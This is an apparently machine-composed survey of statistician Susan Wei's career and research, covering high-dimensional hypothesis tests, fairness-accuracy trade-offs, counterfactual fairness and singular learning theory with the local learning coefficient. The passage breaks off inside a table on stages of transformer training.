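# Susan Wei, statistician: her career and research at Melbourne and Monash

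## Training and academic posts, from Berkeley to Monash

Susan Wei is a statistician who works on the theory of deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Since December 2024 she has been an associate professor in the Department of Econometrics and Business Statistics at Monash University in Melbourne. She trained in the United States, and many of her early papers deal with medical and genetic data. After moving to Australia in 2018, she turned to neural networks, studying the fairness of their predictions and singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function.

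### Berkeley and Chapel Hill

Wei earned a BA in mathematics from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2009. She recalled in an interview for *Susan Wei*, a University of Melbourne staff profile, that mathematics had come easily to her at school but that she found it creative only at Berkeley. She then completed a doctorate in statistics at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 2014. Her CV lists two advisers, Michael R. Kosorok and J. S. Marron, and a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation from 2011 to 2014. Her doctoral work included a paper with each adviser.

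The one with Kosorok concerns missing labels. A classifier normally learns from labelled examples, such as patients marked as having a disease or not. Sometimes nobody has the labels, or they cost too much, but a related continuous measurement is at hand. Wei and Kosorok (2013), in *Latent Supervised Learning*, asked whether that measurement, the surrogate, could do the labels' job. They assumed that a flat boundary divides the patients into two groups according to their other characteristics x, and that the surrogate y follows a different bell curve on each side:

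y ~ N(μ₁, σ₁²) if ω·x ≥ γ, and y ~ N(μ₂, σ₂²) if ω·x < γ

Wei and Kosorok need to estimate the direction ω and the threshold γ. Trying every direction is impractical beyond a few dimensions, so they search a finite list built from the data. They cluster the patients into groups of about ten, split each group in two in every possible way, and take the line joining the centres of the two parts as a candidate direction. They then adjust the candidates using the surrogate and keep the one that makes the observed surrogate values most probable. They proved that the estimate converges to the true boundary as the sample grows, provided the model and some conditions on x hold.

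Wei and Kosorok tried the method on 768 people, some of whom later developed diabetes, with a two-hour insulin reading as the surrogate. The finished rule uses only the other measurements, so they could test it on the 374 people who had no insulin reading. It misclassified 27% of them, compared with 26% for logistic regression, a standard method trained on the true diagnoses, and 29% for plain clustering, so the error rates differed little. They differed more on records of 297 heart patients from Cleveland, where the error was 23% for the new method, 18% for logistic regression, and 40% or more for methods that begin by guessing the labels. In simulations, accuracy fell when the number of characteristics rose from 5 to 25, and Wei and Kosorok called high-dimensional data a major challenge for the method. A follow-up paper, *Latent Supervised Learning for Survival Data* (Wei and Kosorok, 2013),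 extended the method to survival times the same year, with the aim of sorting patients into two risk groups.

High dimension is the whole subject of the paper with Marron. A geneticist may measure ten thousand genes on fifty patients, and with so many more measurements than patients some direction will separate almost any two groups, including groups formed at random. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, illustrated this with two samples of 50 points from the same 1,000-dimensional normal distribution. Projected onto the direction that a linear classifier had found, the samples fell into two clean clusters. Their remedy, DiProPerm, whose journal version appeared in 2016, works as follows:

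1. Train a linear classifier on the two groups and take the direction in which it separates them.
2. Project every point onto that direction and compute one number for the gap between the groups, such as the difference of their means.
3. Shuffle the group labels, retrain the classifier and compute the number again, many times over. If the original number is among the largest 5% of the shuffled ones, reject the hypothesis that both groups come from the same distribution.

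The retraining matters most, because it allows the same overfitting to the shuffled labels as to the real ones. On breast cancer data covering 9,674 genes, Wei and colleagues compared two tumour subtypes, Luminal A and Luminal B, in a study of 50 patients. The projections did not overlap, yet the test found no significant difference. In another study, of 80 patients, the luminal tumours overlapped slightly with two other subtypes, but the difference was highly significant, so judging by the plots would have put the two comparisons in the wrong order.

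The choice of number in step 2 can affect whether the test is valid. Suppose the question is only whether two groups have equal means, and one group is more spread out than the other. For normal data and equal group sizes, the difference of means along the line joining the two centres still gives an exact test. This is because, with n points in each group and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, the difference between the group averages has covariance (Σ₁ + Σ₂)/n, and shuffling the labels leaves that sum unchanged. The argument no longer holds if the difference is divided by the spread within the groups, as in the t-statistic. Shuffling then inflates the divisor, and in high dimensions the test rejects equal means far too often.

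### Lausanne, Minnesota, Melbourne

From April 2014 to December 2015, Wei was a postdoctoral researcher with the statistician Victor Panaretos at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL). In January 2016 she became an assistant professor in the Division of Biostatistics at the University of Minnesota. *Neural Networks and Related Models*, a course page of the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute, describes the post as tenure-track. Her publications from that time include work on survival models and on using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to control blood glucose in type 1 diabetes.

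She left Minnesota in April 2018 and in June joined the School of Mathematics and Statistics at the University of Melbourne as a lecturer, staying until December 2024. Her doctoral students there included Edmund Lau, Aoqi Zuo and Kenyon Ng. She supervised Lau jointly with the mathematician Daniel Murfet, and Zuo jointly with Mingming Gong. She was also a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind in Sydney, from June to December 2023 according to her website but in 2024 according to her CV. In January 2024 she and Peter Bartlett ran Deep Learning Down Under, a week-long workshop in Lorne, Australia, with funding from Google Research. She took up her post at Monash that December, and her website still listed it as current in June 2026.

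### Fairness research

In 2020 the Australian Research Council gave Wei a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award. Her CV dates the award 2020–2023, while Monash University lists the project, "Making Machine Learning Fair(er)", as running from March 2020 to December 2025. In AMSI's 2021 *Meet the Speaker* interview, she said the award was for studying algorithmic fairness. She was then working on training data with strong sample bias, and had loans and admissions in mind as applications.

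In *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, Wei and Niethammer (2020) argue that fairness and accuracy compete, and that it is sensible to map the possible compromises. (The journal version came out in 2022; Marc Niethammer is a computer scientist at Chapel Hill.) They start from the extreme case of a classifier that decides at random, which treats all groups alike but is useless. A setting of a network's weights is Pareto optimal if no other setting does at least as well on both fairness and accuracy and strictly better on one. The Pareto front is the set of all Pareto optimal settings. A regulator could use it to choose a network with an acceptable trade-off.

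The usual way to find such networks is to minimise a weighted sum:

error + λ × unfairness

and to repeat this for different values of λ. Geometrically, each λ slides a straight line towards the front until the two touch. Where the front bends the wrong way the line never touches it, so no value of λ will produce those compromises. Wei and Niethammer instead rescale both quantities and minimise the larger of the two weighted terms:

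max{(1 − λ) × error, λ × unfairness}

This is the Chebyshev scheme from optimisation theory, which in principle reaches every point of the front for some λ and needs no extra computation. It can also return points that are not quite optimal, because another setting does equally well on one criterion and better on the other.

In the experiments, networks predicted income from census data and reoffending from criminal records. Each run used 15 values of λ and 100 splits of the data to produce 1,500 networks, and Wei and Niethammer kept those that no other network beat. Scored on the causal fairness measure they had designed, the better version of their method left 44, 33 and 89 such networks on the three tasks. A rival method, in which a second network tries to guess a person's race or sex from the predictions, left 13, 9 and 27. This comparison is limited because the rival was not trained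 on the fairness measure used for scoring, so the methods differ in both the penalty and the way they combine it with the error. The case for the Chebyshev scheme over a weighted sum rests mainly on the theory, and Wei and Niethammer report that many different weights gave nearly identical networks.

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) cites Wei and Niethammer's work among algorithms for finding fairer alternatives to a given model. In *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), a new method for tracing the front clearly beats one that builds fairness into the training of a logistic regression. Wei and Niethammer also intervene during training, so their method may fall short in the same way, although their classifiers were neural networks.

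In her papers with Zuo and Gong, Wei defines fairness by cause and effect. A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had, say, that person's sex been different. One way to guarantee this is to predict only from variables that sex does not influence, directly or indirectly. Identifying those variables requires a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Data alone usually determine only some of the arrows, since several graphs can imply the same pattern of statistical independence.

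Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) acknowledge Wei's award in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*. Their test uses a partially known causal graph to sort the other variables into those the sensitive attribute certainly influences, certainly does not influence, and possibly influences, without listing every graph that fits the data. If nothing else in the graph causes the sensitive attribute, the "possibly" class is empty, and the partial graph works as well as the full one. This condition is often reasonable, since, for example, neither education nor salary causes a person's sex.

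They applied this to the mathematics grades of 395 secondary-school students. In the learned graph, sex influenced four variables: weekday drinking, weekend drinking, going out and study time. In a model that used all the variables, switching a student's sex changed the predicted grade by 0.76 points on average. Removing sex from the inputs reduced this to 0.25, and removing the four variables as well reduced it to zero. The typical prediction error rose only slightly, from 3.49 to 3.51. The zero is guaranteed by construction if the graph is correct, but 395 records are few for learning a graph. On simulated data, fairness reduced accuracy much more. With ten variables, the prediction error rose from 0.62 to 1.14.

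Discarding every influenced variable is a blunt rule, and Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024) relax it in two ways in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*. First, they let the user declare some causal routes legitimate. For instance, a construction firm may select for strength even though sex affects strength. Second, they keep all the variables in the model and penalise any effect that setting the sensitive attribute by intervention still has on the prediction when the legitimate attributes are held fixed. To compute that effect, they prove that adding the prediction to a partial graph, with an arrow from every variable into it, leaves a valid partial graph. The effect cannot always be computed from such a graph, so they also work out when it can. Their objective is the error plus λ times the unfairness, even though Wei and Niethammer had criticised this weighted sum.

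Both causal papers assume that the sample has no selection bias. That is a serious restriction, given the biased training data Wei discussed in 2021. For example, records of reoffending cover only the people who were caught.

### A statistician's view of uncertainty

The University of Melbourne described Wei as classically trained and said she had "reinvented herself as a deep learning researcher" since arriving there. In the same profile, she still called herself a statistician, "someone who grapples with understanding and quantifying uncertainty". She joked to AMSI that this is why nobody ever gets a definite answer from a statistician, and said she hoped to help explain theoretically why deep learning works as well as it does.

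Much of her later research expresses uncertainty in the Bayesian way, as probabilities over the unknown parameters of a model. The prior is the probability distribution one gives those parameters before seeing any data. The posterior is the distribution after the data have been seen, and Bayes' rule supplies it: multiply the prior probability of each parameter value by the probability that value gives to the data, then rescale so that everything sums to one. The posterior predictive distribution is the forecast for the next observation, averaged over the posterior. In symbols, with parameters w, data D and next observation x:

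p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

p(x | D) = ∫ p(x | w) p(w | D) dw

If a coin has an unknown chance of heads, and the prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after eight heads in ten tosses the posterior peaks at 0.8 but still gives some weight to 0.6 and 0.9. The best-fitting value alone gives a 0.8 chance of heads on the next toss. Averaging over the whole posterior gives 0.75, which is slightly more cautious because ten tosses leave the coin's true chance of heads uncertain. In a neural network the parameters are the weights, often millions of them, and nobody can compute the average exactly.

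## How she came to singular learning theory: the 2020 paper with Daniel Murfet

Singular learning theory is largely the work of the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe, who developed it with his students over some twenty years. It describes how the posterior behaves in models, such as neural networks, that violate the assumptions behind much of classical statistics. Wei's first published work on the subject was a preprint from October 2020, two years after she arrived in Melbourne. Her colleague Daniel Murfet was the first author.

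In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a May 2024 episode of the podcast AXRP, Murfet calls himself an algebraic geometer by training, meaning that he studied the shapes defined by polynomial equations. He began to follow deep learning in the early 2010s but regarded it as engineering. He changed his mind after DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and a 2017 paper on scaling laws, which he says he read in 2019. In that paper, Joel Hestness and colleagues found that a network's error falls predictably as its training data grow. Looking for a way into the field that used the mathematics he knew, Murfet returned to Watanabe's book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, which he had opened years before and put away because he could not believe that geometry was useful for statistics.

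Wei's route to singular learning theory is hard to trace. The University of Melbourne profile that describes her turn to deep learning mentions no collaborator. Murfet told AXRP that he, Wei and a few others started on the theory when hardly anyone else was interested, but he didn't say who approached whom, and Wei seems to have published no account of it. Her name comes first on the journal version, *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good* (2022), which she published with Murfet and colleagues. The paper acknowledges the Australian Research Council award she held for fairness research.

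### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite. This matrix measures how strongly the model's probabilities respond to each small change in the parameters, so the second condition means that every such change has a detectable effect on the data. A model that fails either condition is singular.

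Neural networks fail both. In a ReLU network, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Wei and colleagues prove that this symmetry alone makes the Fisher matrix degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

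This undermines a standard tool, the Laplace approximation, which replaces a posterior that is hard to work with by a normal distribution with the same peak and curvature there. The calculation divides by the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures. Where the weights can move without changing the function, the curvature is zero, so the determinant is zero and the division fails. More data do not help, because the posterior of a singular model need not become bell-shaped.

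The Bayesian information criterion, a common formula for choosing between models, rests on the same approximation. Ideally one would compare models by their free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the data, averaged over its prior. The criterion estimates it as

misfit + (d/2) log n

where the misfit is the negative log-likelihood at the best setting, d is the number of parameters and n the number of observations. With millions of parameters the penalty is so large that one should almost never choose a neural network. Wei and colleagues call this argument a serious mathematical error, since networks are not regular. Watanabe's formula covers both cases:

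misfit + λ log n

Here λ is the learning coefficient, also called the real log canonical threshold, and the misfit is evaluated at a true parameter. In a regular model, λ equals d/2 and the formulas agree. In a singular model that can represent the true distribution, λ is at most d/2 and may be much smaller.

### What the learning coefficient measures

The Kullback–Leibler divergence K(w) measures how far the model with weights w is from the true distribution, and it is zero exactly when the two match. V(t) is the prior probability of all the weights with K(w) < t, which make the model "almost true". As t shrinks, V(t) falls roughly in proportion to t^λ, so λ measures how quickly such weights become rare.

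An example with one parameter shows this. If K(w) = w², the values of w with K(w) below 0.0001 form an interval of width 0.02, and λ is 1/2. If K(w) = w⁴, as happens up to a constant when the model's output is w²x and the true function is zero, the interval is ten times as wide and λ is 1/4. Both models have one parameter and one best value, but the second can get close to the truth with a less precise value of w.

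In the simplest singular models, moving the parameters in some directions doesn't change the model, and K is a sum of squares in the remaining d′ directions. Then λ is d′/2, half the number of parameters that affect the model. Neural networks are generally more complicated. Their true parameters form sets that cross and have corners, and 2λ need not be a whole number.

Wei and colleagues use this to correct the deep learning folklore that networks generalise well when training ends in a "flat" minimum, where the error curves only gently. If the d′ curvatures are c₁, c₂ and so on, V(t) is proportional to t^(d′/2) divided by the square root of their product. For small t, the exponent matters far more than the curvatures, so the number of flat directions matters more than how gently the others curve.

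The coefficient λ also determines the leading term of the forecast error. The expected error of the posterior predictive distribution, again measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the expected increase in free energy from one more observation, minus the part due to noise. This is about λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, or roughly λ/n. A forecast from the single best parameter setting has an error of C/n, where C is another constant. In regular models λ and C both equal d/2, so averaging over the posterior doesn't reduce the leading term, but in singular models λ is smaller than C, so averaging should give a smaller error.

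### The first experiment: sampling the last layers

Nobody can average over the whole posterior of a realistic network, so Wei and colleagues asked whether averaging over the last layers alone would help. They used small networks with three inputs and three outputs. The early part had one or five hidden layers of five neurons each. Two 3 × 3 weight matrices followed, A and then B, with or without a ReLU between them. The true function came from the same kind of network with random weights.

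They trained each network in the usual way to get a single best setting, then froze the early layers. For the rest they drew samples from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each setting in proportion to its probability, either over both matrices or over B alone. They also tried the Laplace approximation. With 30 training sets at each sample size, they plotted the average error against 1/n and measured the slope, which estimates the constant in the error formula. The preprint gives these slopes (lower is better):

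| Hidden layers | Step between A and B | Single best setting | Sampling B | Sampling A and B | Laplace over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10.7 | 6.4 | 9.7 | 2,155 |
| 5 | none | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 2,039 |
| 1 | ReLU | 5.34 | 3.15 | 3.12 | 1,121 |
| 5 | ReLU | 1.98 | 1.47 | 0.84 | 1,416 |

Sampling did better than the single setting in all four networks, though only slightly in the second. The advantage grew when the initial training used small random batches of data. With those batches, the slope for the network with one hidden layer and a ReLU step was 35.6 for the single setting and 10.7 for sampling B.

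Wei and colleagues had expected sampling both matrices to work best, because it comes closer to the full posterior, but sampling B alone often did better. They suggest that the random walk works poorly on the singular posterior over A and B together.

The Laplace approximation over both matrices gave infinite slopes every time, which fits the theory, but the huge values for B alone do not. With everything else frozen, the output is linear in B, and both the noise and the prior are normal, so the posterior over B is exactly normal. A Laplace approximation centred on the posterior's peak should therefore have matched the sampler. The gap between them probably comes from how the approximation was computed, so it is poor evidence about singular models.

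### The second experiment: a more complicated truth

In a regular model λ depends only on the number of parameters, but in a singular model it also depends on the true function. The simpler that function is relative to the network, the more ways the network can express it and the lower λ should be. To check this, Wei and colleagues took a network with two inputs and five hidden neurons, which has 21 parameters. The true functions used three, four or five of the neurons, with weights pointing in evenly spaced directions, so that each neuron bent the function's graph along a different line.

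To estimate λ, they used another of Watanabe's results, that the average misfit rises linearly with the temperature of the posterior, with slope λ. A higher temperature gives the data less weight. They sampled 20,000 settings at each of five temperatures, fitted a straight line and averaged the results over three data sets of 1,000 observations. The estimates in the preprint were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555 for three, four and five neurons. These are in the predicted order, but the differences between them, about 0.013 and 0.016, are smaller than the standard deviations of the first two estimates, 0.027 and 0.025 (the third's is 0.002), so the trend is weak evidence by itself.

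How low the estimates are is more striking. If the model were regular, λ would be 21/2 = 10.5 (the journal version prints 10.75) and the penalty would be 10.5 × log 1000, or about 72.5. With the estimated λ of 0.555, the penalty is about 3.8. In terms of probability, that difference favours the network by a factor of nearly 10³⁰.

With all five neurons in use, five rescalings leave the function unchanged, so a simple count gives 16 parameters that matter and a λ of 8, which lies in between. In the journal version, Wei and colleagues still report an estimate more than ten times lower. They conclude that K is not shaped like a sum of squares near the true parameters.

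There is reason to trust the count over the estimate. Each neuron has its own crease, so the rescalings are the only small changes that leave the function unchanged to first order. K must therefore be quadratic in the other 16 directions, which makes λ equal to 8. The temperatures may explain the discrepancy. They reduced the weight of the data to about a tenth, equivalent to some 100 observations, with noise about as large as the height of the whole surface. The creases may have barely affected the sampler, and a network that fits only a constant has a λ of 0.5, close to all three estimates. With λ at 8, the penalty is about 55, still below 72.5, so the criticism of the standard criterion holds, but the reduction is much smaller.

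### Limits that Wei and colleagues state

The central results assume realisability, which means that some setting of the weights reproduces the truth exactly. Real data rarely meet this assumption. When Wei and colleagues repeated the first experiment with truths outside the model, they found the same ordering overall. But in the networks with five hidden layers, a straight line explained less than 30% of the variation in error, so those slopes mean little. Wei and her colleagues also suggest that the scaling laws that had caught Murfet's attention may reflect new phenomena in the unrealisable case.

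The theory also requires K to be analytic, which roughly means smooth enough to equal its own power series. ReLU networks violate this. Even shifting a single ReLU neuron by b gives a K whose third derivative jumps at b = 0. As a check, they repeated the second experiment with a smooth function that closely approximates the ReLU, and the estimates were nearly identical.

Wei and her coauthors concede that the λ/n law has limited practical use while nobody can compute the full posterior predictive distribution. With approximations such as variational inference, which picks the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, the coefficient for free energy may differ from the one for error. In 2022 they knew of no way to estimate λ for a modern network, and how Bayesian learning relates to ordinary training was also an open question.

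### Does the theory explain generalisation?

Wei and colleagues conclude that large networks need singularities to generalise well. Jesse Hoogland went further in a later introduction to the theory, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, which linked complex singularities to simpler functions and simpler functions to better generalisation. Joar Skalse (2023), who had also researched why neural networks generalise, disputed this argument in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

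Skalse notes that a polynomial with 500,000 coefficients, fitted to 50,000 points, will usually predict badly, while a neural network of that size trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits predicts well. Redundant weights cannot fully explain this, because such networks can also fit random labels. The networks must therefore be biased towards simple functions among those that fit. Skalse argues that this bias depends on the prior and on the map from weights to functions, and that singular learning theory abstracts away from both. A low λ means that a function is easy to express in a given model, but the function may still be complicated.

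Skalse's example is a polynomial of degree four with 15 parameters. The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Skalse holds that λ is lower for x⁴ than for simpler solutions, because the parameters can move in more directions without changing the function. Murfet replied that he was not sure which was lower. If the data are spread over many values of x, λ is 2.5 for every polynomial in the family, because each coefficient contributes 1/2 whatever its value. But a different model supports Skalse's general point. If the coefficient of x² is written as 1 + θ³, λ is 1/6 when the true function is x² and 1/2 when it is zero, so the more complicated function has the lower λ.

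Murfet accepted the general point but separated two questions. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with far too many parameters can generalise at all, despite the (d/2) log n penalty. He thinks it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on real data, since most of its theorems hold for all singular models. He maintained that it still narrows that problem to why λ and a few related quantities are low for real networks and data. Skalse agreed that this was exactly his criticism, but found it less mysterious than Murfet did that such models can generalise at all. Murfet also conceded that some introductions had misled readers, and said he now valued the theory for studying abrupt changes during learning. Liam Carroll does warn in *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, one of the introductions under discussion, that the theory's bearing on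 modern deep learning is speculative.

Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam was less willing to concede. In his reply, posted as *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* (the title misspells his name), he points out that the theory does not ignore the map from parameters to distributions, because λ is computed from that map, the truth and the prior. He adds that the λ/n law also concerns generalisation, though in the Bayesian sense. Both points are correct, but neither shows that λ will be small for the functions that occur in practice.

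Another commenter tried to fill that gap with an argument similar to Wei and colleagues' second experiment. The commenter argued that if a three-neuron network generates the data and a four-neuron network learns from them, the spare neuron adds freedom and lowers λ, so networks learn such data more easily. Skalse replied that this assumes the world resembles a small network, and so assumes the match between the network's inductive biases and reality that needs explaining.

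They also disagreed about sample size. Watanabe's theorems describe what happens as the amount of data grows without bound, and Skalse says classical theory already guarantees good generalisation in that limit. Murfet regards the usefulness of the limit as an empirical question, and reported that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well on fairly small samples in a toy model. Dmitry Vaintrob is more doubtful about large networks. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he warns that with finite data the error in the approximation could grow exponentially with something like the number of parameters.

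## Measuring the complexity of trained networks, 2021 to 2025

After the 2022 paper, there was still no practical way to average over the posterior of a whole network or to estimate λ for a modern one. Wei worked on both problems with her doctoral student Edmund Lau.

### Approximating the posterior

Most researchers who use variational inference look for the closest normal distribution, whose shape does not suit the posterior of a neural network. Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, designed a family of distributions that suits it better. (The journal version appeared in 2024.)

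They started from the resolution of singularities, a theorem by the mathematician Heisuke Hironaka. It guarantees that near the true parameters there are new coordinates ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on in which the divergence K from the truth is a single product of powers:

K = ξ₁^(2k₁) · ξ₂^(2k₂) ⋯

Changing coordinates also stretches or shrinks volumes, by a factor that behaves like ξ₁^(h₁) · ξ₂^(h₂) ⋯. For large n, the posterior is then a mixture of pieces with the standard form

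exp(−nK) · ξ₁^(h₁) · ξ₂^(h₂) ⋯

and λ is the smallest of the ratios (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). Take K = w₁² + w₂², which is a sum. Setting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns it into u²(1 + v²). The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so it does not affect the exponents, and the substitution changes areas by a factor of |u|. For u, then, k = 1 and h = 1, which gives λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

In one dimension, the generalised gamma distribution has a density of the standard form, proportional to ξ^h exp(−βξ^(2k)). Wei and Lau built on an idealised family that Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer proposed in 2020, which multiplies such distributions together in the right coordinates. They proved that the gap between the family's free energy and the true free energy stays bounded as n grows, whereas the gap for a badly matched family grows like log n. The proof uses the expected misfit in place of the misfit on actual data, and it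 assumes that the model can represent the truth and that only one coordinate attains the smallest ratio.

Nobody can compute Hironaka's coordinates for a realistic network, so Wei and Lau trained a second, invertible network (a normalising flow) to learn them. The theorem applies to this method only if the flow is flexible enough to represent the right coordinates.

In the experiments, Wei and Lau applied the same flow to either gamma or normal distributions and compared the results on networks with 14 to 560 weights. With the less flexible flows, the gamma version reached a clearly lower free energy on ReLU and linear networks. The difference shrank with the most flexible flow, and the normal version sometimes did better on networks with tanh, a smooth activation function.

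A lower free energy did not reliably bring better predictions, because an approximation, unlike the exact posterior, can have different coefficients for free energy and for error. The two measures agreed throughout only on the linear networks. On one tanh network with 115 hidden neurons, the gamma version had a higher free energy but better predictions. Wei and Lau conclude that the common practice of judging an approximation to the posterior by its test predictions is risky. Their own method is limited to networks much smaller than modern ones, because normalising flows do not scale to that size.

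### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Wei and Murfet estimated λ by studying the region around a single trained network instead of the whole posterior. They posted a first version in August 2023. Zach Furman and George Wang of Timaeus, an AI safety research non-profit, co-authored the version that appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2025.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapts Watanabe's definition by counting only weights near w*, a setting of the weights at which the loss (the average misfit per example) has a local minimum. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of that minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, and this λ is the local learning coefficient. Unlike Watanabe's λ, which describes the best weights anywhere in the model, it can differ between two networks with the same architecture. The local definition does not require the model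 to represent the truth exactly, although Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether real data meet the weaker condition they assume.

They illustrate the definition with two losses, each a function of two weights. For w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, which is already a product of powers, the ratios are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ is 1/4. In a square with sides from −1 to 1, the weights with a loss below 0.0001 fill about 0.008% of the area in the first example and 19% in the second.

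One can also read λ as an amount of information. Picking out the low-loss region takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the region's share of the surrounding volume. Halving an already small ε adds λ bits, which is one bit for w₁² + w₂² and a quarter of a bit for w₁²w₂⁴.

The coefficient has an advantage over measures of flatness based on curvature. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change the curvature of the loss without changing the network's function, but it doesn't change the coefficient. This is because a smooth, invertible change of coordinates alters small volumes only by a bounded factor, which doesn't affect the exponent.

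In an appendix, Lau and colleagues accept Joar Skalse's objection that a low λ need not mean a simple function, and construct a model in which a random lookup table has a lower λ than a simple function. They suspect that λ depends less on the choice of model for neural networks, but leave that for future work.

### Estimating the coefficient

The estimate measures how much the loss rises, on average, when the weights move at random around w*:

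λ̂ = nβ × (average loss near w* − loss at w*), with β = 1/log n

The average runs over weights w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where L is the loss on the n training examples. The first term favours low loss and the second keeps w close to w*, more tightly the larger γ is. Where γ has little effect, each direction with ordinary quadratic curvature adds 1/2 to the estimate, and flatter directions add less.

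To draw such weights, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise. It starts at w* and repeats the step

change in w = (s/2) × [−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + random noise of variance s

with the gradient ∇L computed on a small random batch of data. The gradient term lowers the loss, the γ term pulls the weights back towards w*, and the noise keeps them moving. In the main experiments, Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of the steps and averaged the loss over the rest.

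Small batches greatly reduce computation but remove the guarantee that the samples come from the right distribution. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, noted that the first version of the method had recovered known values only in models with two parameters. They compared the method with a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step. The two gave almost identical estimates on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons.

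They also tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another with no activation function in between. The result is a linear function, but many combinations of matrices give the same one, so the model is singular. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi had recently derived the exact learning coefficient for this case. Across more than 500 experiments on randomly generated networks, with roughly a thousand to 100 million parameters, the estimates followed Aoyagi's values closely, even at weights found by ordinary training. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest learning coefficient among all the best weight settings, while each estimate concerns only one of them, so the match was a little closer than the theory guarantees.

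No exact values exist for deep nonlinear networks, so Lau and colleagues rely on comparisons. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs and varied one training setting at a time. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all produced lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy. The training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it did not distinguish between them. The correlation was consistent, but the experiment does not show that lower λ caused the higher accuracy.

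The estimator needs careful tuning. Steps that are too small or too few make the estimate too low. Steps that are too large make it too high or cause the calculation to fail. If the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than w*, the estimate can even be negative. Lau and colleagues removed such failures from the ResNet18 results by hand. They have conjectured, but not proved, that replacing a strict neighbourhood of w* with the γ term leaves λ unchanged.

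*From Global to Local* (2025) tested samplers on attention heads, which are components of the transformers behind today's language models. It found that the standard sampler could return plausible but wrong values without warning. A variant that adapts the step size to each weight was more stable, and it failed visibly when the steps were too large. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), a study of transformers, uses this kind of adaptive sampler.

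### Does ordinary training resemble Bayesian learning?

Singular learning theory describes how a posterior changes as data arrive, whereas ordinary training adjusts a single set of weights to reduce the loss on a fixed data set. Chen, Lau and colleagues, including Wei and Murfet, compared the two processes in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), using a network small enough that they could calculate λ exactly.

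The toy model, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, compresses several inputs into fewer dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. Chen and colleagues used six inputs and two dimensions, so the weights form six arrows in a plane. They proved that several regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero. In the pentagon, five arrows point in evenly spaced directions and the sixth has length zero, while the hexagon uses all six. The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon, 0.048 against 0.069. Its λ is higher, 8.5 against 7, because it fixes three more parameters, two for the extra arrow and one for a constant.

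In the free energy, the hexagon's advantage in loss grows in proportion to the number of observations, n, while its penalty for complexity grows only as log n. The posterior should therefore favour the pentagon when n is small and switch to the hexagon as n grows. The formula predicts the switch at about 600 observations. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior, using ten data sets at each size, and saw the switch between 600 and 700. This supports the theory at a finite sample size, although they could not classify the samples reliably below 400 observations.

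They then trained the network in the ordinary way. The loss stayed level for long periods at values matching the known critical points, then dropped suddenly. The estimated λ rose with each drop. But the switch from pentagon to hexagon, the clearest one in the posterior, never appeared in training.

Chen and colleagues propose that whenever training jumps between two arrangements, the posterior also switches between them at some sample size. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. The posterior may switch without a matching jump in training, since a barrier of high loss may separate the two arrangements. Their analysis supported the hypothesis for all but two of the jumps they saw, and was inconclusive for those two. The estimates of λ were negative at the most degenerate points, so only their order is informative there. The experiment provides good evidence that the same critical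 points shape both training and the posterior, but weaker evidence that both pass through those points in the same way.

### Stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the estimator to networks whose exact λ is unknown. They trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and a transformer with about 50,000 that solves regression problems from examples in its input. They estimated λ throughout training and placed a boundary wherever the curve levelled off. They looked for changes in the networks' behaviour only after placing these boundaries.

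Both runs had five stages. Those of the language model were:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model predicted the next token (a word or part of one) from the current token alone |
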